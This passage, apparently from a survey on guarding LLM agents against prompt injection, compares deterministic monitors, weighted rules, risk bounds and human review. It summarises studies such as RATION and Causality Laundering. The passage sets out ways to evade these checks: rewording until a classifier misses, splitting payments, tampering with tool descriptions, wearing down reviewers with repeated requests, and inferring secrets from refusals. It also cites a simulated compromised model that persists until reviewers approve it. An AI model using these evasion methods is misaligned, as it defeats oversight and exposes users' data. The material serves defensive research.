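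The result shows that a deterministic monitor need not have the lower error rate on a fixed set of attacks. It doesn't refute the argument about retries, because these attacks did not adapt to the defences. The paper's claim that a persistent attacker defeats every detector comes from a simulation that assumes detectors weaken with each attempt, and the larger model's results contradicted that assumption.

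Evidence about deterministic monitors under adaptive attack is also limited. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a favourable first result, but only for a single weak attack on one weak model. The paper describes robustness against a serious adaptive attacker as unproven.

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. Dongol proves that a monitor can ensure this with a fence. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that planted text could make it call. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs, verified the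 theorem.

The number of attempts doesn't matter here, because the monitor denies all of them. But the theorem assumes that the agent's plan is fixed in advance, that each planted instruction produces a single call, and that the attacker sees messages but not their timing. The fence can also block legitimate work. If email is one of the revoked tools, the agent can't reply to a message after reading it. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call is relatively secure too, so a company has to measure task completion separately.

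### When the policy needs judgement

The usual reply is that many policies contain terms that a simple comparison can't settle, such as "customers' personal data" in the office policy. If a classifier looks for such data and misses 1% of cases, the calculation above still applies, because an attacker could keep rewording the message until the classifier missed the data and the recorded fact was wrong.

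The company could instead use a cruder predicate, such as whether the agent has opened a customer file, but the rule would then wrongly block some acceptable actions instead of wrongly allowing some unacceptable ones.

The choice of policy can also introduce uncertainty. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested a deterministic defence against an attacker who knew how it worked. No attack succeeded in any of the four task groups when ideal policies were supplied in advance. When a language model selected the policy, the attacker succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios but in none of the other three groups.

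Deterministic enforcement can't make an uncertain fact certain, but fixed rules can limit which decisions an error affects. An attacker who deceives the personal-data classifier still can't get around a separate ban on email to the courier, because that ban depends only on the address. In a Markov logic network, a wrong score or a badly chosen weight can also change decisions about the courier. How much this matters depends on how many of a company's requirements use facts that software can check reliably.

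### Which requirements code can enforce

Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, and found that 61% stated no requirements and another 24% stated only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". They then analysed three sets of requirements in detail, covering customer service (τ²-Bench), a voice assistant for cars (CAR-bench) and an assistant for medical records (MedAgentBench). MedAgentBench had no such requirements, so they generated a policy for it with language models and an automated hazard analysis.

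Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). These were 42 of the 51 for customer service, 17 of the 18 for the car and 34 of the 57 for medical records. Simple measures, such as checking a call's arguments or requiring the user's confirmation, were enough for 88 of these, and the other five needed rules about order or the flow of data.

Most of the requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups:

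- how the agent should speak, such as keeping a neutral tone
- a ban on making things up
- the order in which it should hold a conversation
- terms that need common sense, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation

The 74% figure probably overstates the share a company would find in its own handbook. Two of the three policies come from the small minority of benchmarks that state clear rules, and a model generated the third after being asked for verifiable rules. All three also cover agents with a limited job and few tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had verifiable rules that applied across tasks.

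Some of the remaining requirements become enforceable if the company rewords them. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". Code can check that, but a customer who writes "I want my money back for the delay" would be refused. The agent could also tell a customer to type the word, although the original requirement was meant to stop it from offering compensation unprompted.

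### Safety and task success with symbolic guardrails

Hong and colleagues then enforced these requirements in code, which they call symbolic guardrails, and ran the agents with and without them. The policy was in the prompt in both conditions:

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Task success without | Task success with | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
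| τ²-Bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

On 50 further medical tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent, 62% of runs without guardrails violated a requirement. With guardrails, the rate was zero in every test. It had to be zero, because the same code blocked violations and counted them.

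The results for task success are more informative and give no sign that the guardrails made agents less useful. Two of the four gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The airline gains were six extra tasks out of 50 for GPT-4o and one for GPT-5. The medical gain also depends on the baseline. With the benchmark's original, more general tools, the agent succeeded in 64% of tasks without guardrails, and the rise from there to 67% was not significant (p = 0.27). Hong and colleagues suggest that error messages helped blocked agents recover, as may have happened with FORGE.

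Some of the checks rely on information from the model. To stop an agent from cancelling a stranger's ticket, the guardrail adds a user ID to the cancellation call and compares it with the ticket owner's ID. In the tests, the model filled in that user ID. If a dishonest customer gives the agent the owner's ID, the IDs will match and the cancellation will run. A safer version would take the ID from the customer's login, as AWS's discount policy does for the customer's status.

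### A payment limit

Suppose the office agent may pay invoices of up to $500 without approval. A hard rule compares the amount in the call with 500. If every payment passes through the monitor, no larger payment can run without approval, however often an attacker tries. The check should take a few milliseconds, as AgentSpec's simple predicates did. The main drawback is that the agent must also ask for approval of every legitimate invoice just over the limit, such as one for $510.

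An attacker can respond by making ten payments of $450. Stopping this requires a limit on the running total, which Surapani and colleagues call an aggregation bound. This limit can also fail if the monitor checks two payments at once and neither check includes the other payment. To prevent this, the monitor should reserve each amount before it allows the payment.

A payment can also become forbidden while it waits to run. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading order that the system approves and queues. Before the order runs, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. Each approval carries the version number of the agent's authority, and lowering the limit changes that number, so the system rejects the order at execution. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

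A weighted rule gives a much weaker guarantee. Suppose "block payments over $500" has a weight of 2 and "pay regular suppliers" has a weight of 3. For a payment of $5,000 to a regular supplier, the probability of "block" is e²/(e² + e³), or about 0.27, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 allows the payment. To enforce the limit, the company would have to set and maintain weights that reproduce a simple comparison of two numbers.

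A risk bound would be safe, but it would take more work to reach the same answer as the hard rule. The amount in the call is known exactly, so the probability that it exceeds $500 is either 0 or 1.

### Personal data in an email

For the office policy, the choice is harder because each method promises something different:

| Method | Promise | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rule with a classifier | No email that the classifier flags leaves without approval | Questions about harmless text | The classifier misses a paraphrase |
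| Hard rule on provenance | No email that depends on a customer file leaves without approval | Questions about most outside email once the agent has read a file | The monitor misses a dependency |
| Weighted rules | None about leaks, though they may rank messages better than one detector does | Choosing weights and a threshold | Unrelated rules shift the probability, or every detector misses the same phrase |
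| Risk bound | Each email's probability of a leak stays below a limit | Tests on labelled texts, and more blocked email if nobody knows how the facts are related | An attacker makes a detector fail more often than it did in the tests |

A risk bound on each action still lets the total risk grow as an agent takes more actions. If the limit is 1% per email, a company that sends 1,000 emails should expect up to ten leaks, whether or not the errors are related. The safe way to keep the chance of any leak during a month to at most 5% is to add up the bounds and stop when they reach 0.05, which allows only five emails at 1% each.

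A risk bound therefore suits data that the company can tolerate leaking occasionally, in text that attackers can't influence. If a single leak would be a disaster, the provenance rule is the better choice, though the company has to accept the extra questions. The company can also use both, with the provenance rule protecting medical complaints and a risk bound covering ordinary order details.

### "Act in the customer's interest"

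Code can't look up whether an action serves a customer's interest, so a company can only write hard rules for particular consequences of that interest, such as "never sell a second warranty for the same product". It can guarantee that an agent follows these rules, but the agent could obey every one and still recommend an expensive plan that the customer doesn't need. Shajari argues more generally that encoding a requirement in a policy doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe whether the agent meets it. Compliance with many social and ethical requirements can't be reliably observed.

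Weighted rules fit this case better than the other two because a customer's interests can conflict. She may want a low price, quick delivery and a long guarantee, and the weights can express how much each matters. They could help the agent rank its options or flag recommendations for someone to review. But they don't guarantee anything about any single recommendation, and learning the weights requires many examples that people have judged. If reviewers disagree, the weights will depend on which reviewers the company asked.

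A risk bound needs a measured failure rate, which requires known correct answers. If the company uses its reviewers' judgements as the answers, the bound limits the probability that those reviewers would object. That could be useful, but it is not the same as protecting the customer. Without any agreed answers, the only safe upper limit on the detector's failure rate is 1, so the monitor would block everything.

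### Hard rules first, then a question

A company can combine the methods by giving them different powers. For each call, the monitor does the following:

1. It blocks the call if a hard rule forbids it, whatever the probability of harm.
2. Otherwise, it estimates the risk and asks a person if the estimate exceeds a threshold.
3. It allows the remaining calls.

The hard rules apply whatever the risk estimate is. An attacker who drives the estimate to zero avoids human review but still can't make a forbidden payment. If the estimate is mistakenly high, someone spends a minute reviewing the call. The reviewer can approve only calls that the hard rules allow, so even a reviewer swayed by a persuasive message can't break them.

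*Toward Safe LLM Agents* recommends a similar combination of probabilistic monitoring for early warning and hard blocks for clear and severe violations. It reports that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% among household agents, which still completed 80% of their tasks. No study in the survey's collection compared that result with those of hard enforcement on the same tasks.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and an attacker can send them repeated requests. If a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, ten requests give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one approval. Blocking all further requests after three would reduce this to 27%. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated reviewers who initially catch 90% of bad requests but become less careful as requests accumulate. With no monitor screening requests before the reviewers saw them, a compromised model that kept submitting requests eventually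 got a severe action approved in every run. Even without reviewer fatigue, it succeeded in 93% of runs.

The simulation also suggests when it is useful to ask reviewers questions. Asking about the most severe calls did not improve the task-limited monitor, which already blocked every severe attack. The attacks that got past it used permitted actions, such as writing a false report or putting a phishing link in an allowed email. Asking about such actions after the agent had read untrusted text reduced the compromised model's success rate from 23% to 9%, but required 0.57 questions per ordinary task. The simulation relies on assumptions about how reviewers behave, so real figures could differ widely.

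A task success rate doesn't show how often an agent has to ask a person, because an agent that asks about everything can still finish its work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore proposes judging deterministic defences by the agent's autonomy, roughly how much it can do without asking a person.

### Accumulated risk in RATION

Another combination uses fixed limits for what the user specified and softer limits for unusual behaviour. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed mainly at the AI company Perplexity. Before a task starts, an LLM extracts limits from the user's request, such as the permitted recipient or a maximum number of emails. It also assigns the task to a category, which comes with a list of permitted tools and thresholds from earlier runs of similar tasks.

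A deterministic monitor then checks each call and blocks any that breaks a limit from the request or uses a tool outside the list. It also counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change something or contact a third party, and the tokens used. Each count has a threshold, which by default is the level that 95% of earlier normal runs stayed below. When a call would push a count over its threshold, the monitor holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider.

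RATION's "risk" is therefore a set of counts, not a probability of harm. The thresholds are not firm limits either, because the monitor multiplies a threshold by 1.5 after each intervention. A threshold that starts at ten calls is above 50 after four interventions. An agent that still follows planted text can propose the call again, and only the hard rules will stop it.

On DTap, a benchmark with 14 kinds of workplace and everyday tasks, RATION reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. The agent completed 69.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 65.7% without a defence. A filter that let an LLM choose the permitted tools reduced the attack success rate further, to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its tasks. On three other benchmarks, RATION kept the attack success rate to at most 1.4%.

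Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time, which shows how much each contributed. The DTap figures here cover only its telecom tasks, and AgentDyn is a benchmark of open-ended tasks:

| Controls in use | Attack success, DTap telecom | Attack success, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| Limits on single calls | 17.2% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
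| Also limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| Also the tool list | 6.4% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| Also thresholds from earlier runs | 6.4% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

The hard limits accounted for most of the blocked attacks. The soft thresholds stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn, they stopped most of the attacks that the hard limits missed, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The limits on totals made a large difference on AgentDyn, which supports tracking an agent's actions over a whole run.

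Du and colleagues also used two automated methods to optimise attacks against RATION on the telecom tasks. The attacks succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time, mostly by exploiting altered tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the team restored the original descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%. RATION used about a third more tokens than the undefended agent. Nearly all the extra tokens were used before or during the agent's own work, since the monitor doesn't need a model.

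### An LLM that judges its own uncertainty

RATION's monitor applies its limits without a model. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) instead uses an LLM judge to approve tasks that no existing policy covers. Task-based access control (TBAC) grants permissions for one task and withdraws them afterwards.

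The judge receives the agent's goal and a list of tools with risk scores. It writes a temporary policy, calculates a combined risk for the tools in it, and estimates how uncertain it is about its plan. If the risk or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a security officer has to approve the policy. Otherwise, the system grants the permissions automatically.

In one example, an agent asks to isolate a compromised database and restore it from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5 out of 10, and restoring the database has a risk of 7.0. The combined risk is the higher figure, 9.5, and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75. These exceed the thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty, so the system sends the request to a person. In the other example, an agent asks to post a count of sales leads to a team channel. The risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the system approves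 the request.

These are invented scenarios, and Fleming and colleagues report no experiments. Nobody knows from this work how often the judge would approve a harmful task. There are also reasons to doubt the numbers it would use:

- Taking the highest tool score misses dangerous combinations. If reading complaints scores 3 and sending email scores 4, a task that does both scores only 4, although together they can leak customer data.
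- One suggested measure of uncertainty is how much the judge's answers vary when it repeats the task. If planted text misleads it in the same way every time, the answers will agree and the uncertainty will look low.
- The thresholds mean little unless someone has compared the uncertainty scores with actual mistakes. Fleming and colleagues leave this calibration to future work, along with defences against prompt injection aimed at the scores.

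A company could still use such a judge to decide which requests a person should see first. But hard rules would have to check the policy the judge writes before granting any permission, and ordinary code could calculate the highest tool score more reliably than the model.

### What a refusal can reveal

Even a correct refusal can leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack in which planted text tells an agent to read a protected file. The monitor blocks the read and returns "permission denied" rather than "file not found", which reveals that the file exists. The agent then emails that fact to the attacker, although no text from the file entered its context.

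The information an attacker gains from refusals can also accumulate. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities, so an attacker who makes the agent test many file names could learn a good deal about a customer archive. A monitor that returns its risk score would reveal even more, because the attacker could see whether each rewording brought the message closer to the threshold.

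Chinaei argues that FIDES and FORGE (formerly PCAS) miss this leak because a blocked read returns no data to trace. Chinaei's monitor records each refusal and marks the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a small test, it blocked all three attacks, while a simpler provenance check missed them all. An attacker could try to avoid the mark by inserting an unrelated call after the refusal. Marking every later call would prevent this but could block much of the agent's remaining work.

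Dongol proves that refusals can leak a secret. In one model, an attacker plants text that makes the agent call an internal tool, which a user's private setting either permits or forbids. The attacker learns the setting if an error message or public log shows refusals, but learns nothing if refusals are hidden.

A visible success can reveal the same kind of information. For example, planted text might tell the agent to load an approved newsletter page if a customer has complained of an injury, and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor blocks the forbidden page, but anyone who can see whether the newsletter request arrives learns whether a customer has complained. The timing of a success can also reveal information. If the monitor allows only the exact reply that a user approved, planted text can make the agent try to send a private value early. The attempt succeeds only if the value equals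 the approved reply, so an attacker who sees an early reply learns that they match.

Detailed error messages may help agents recover from a block, but they can also cause such leaks. The monitor can reduce this risk by explaining the rule without revealing the protected fact. For example, "Outside email needs the user's approval" helps the office agent and reveals little about any customer, whereas "Blocked because complaint 41 mentions an injury" discloses the information the monitor was protecting.
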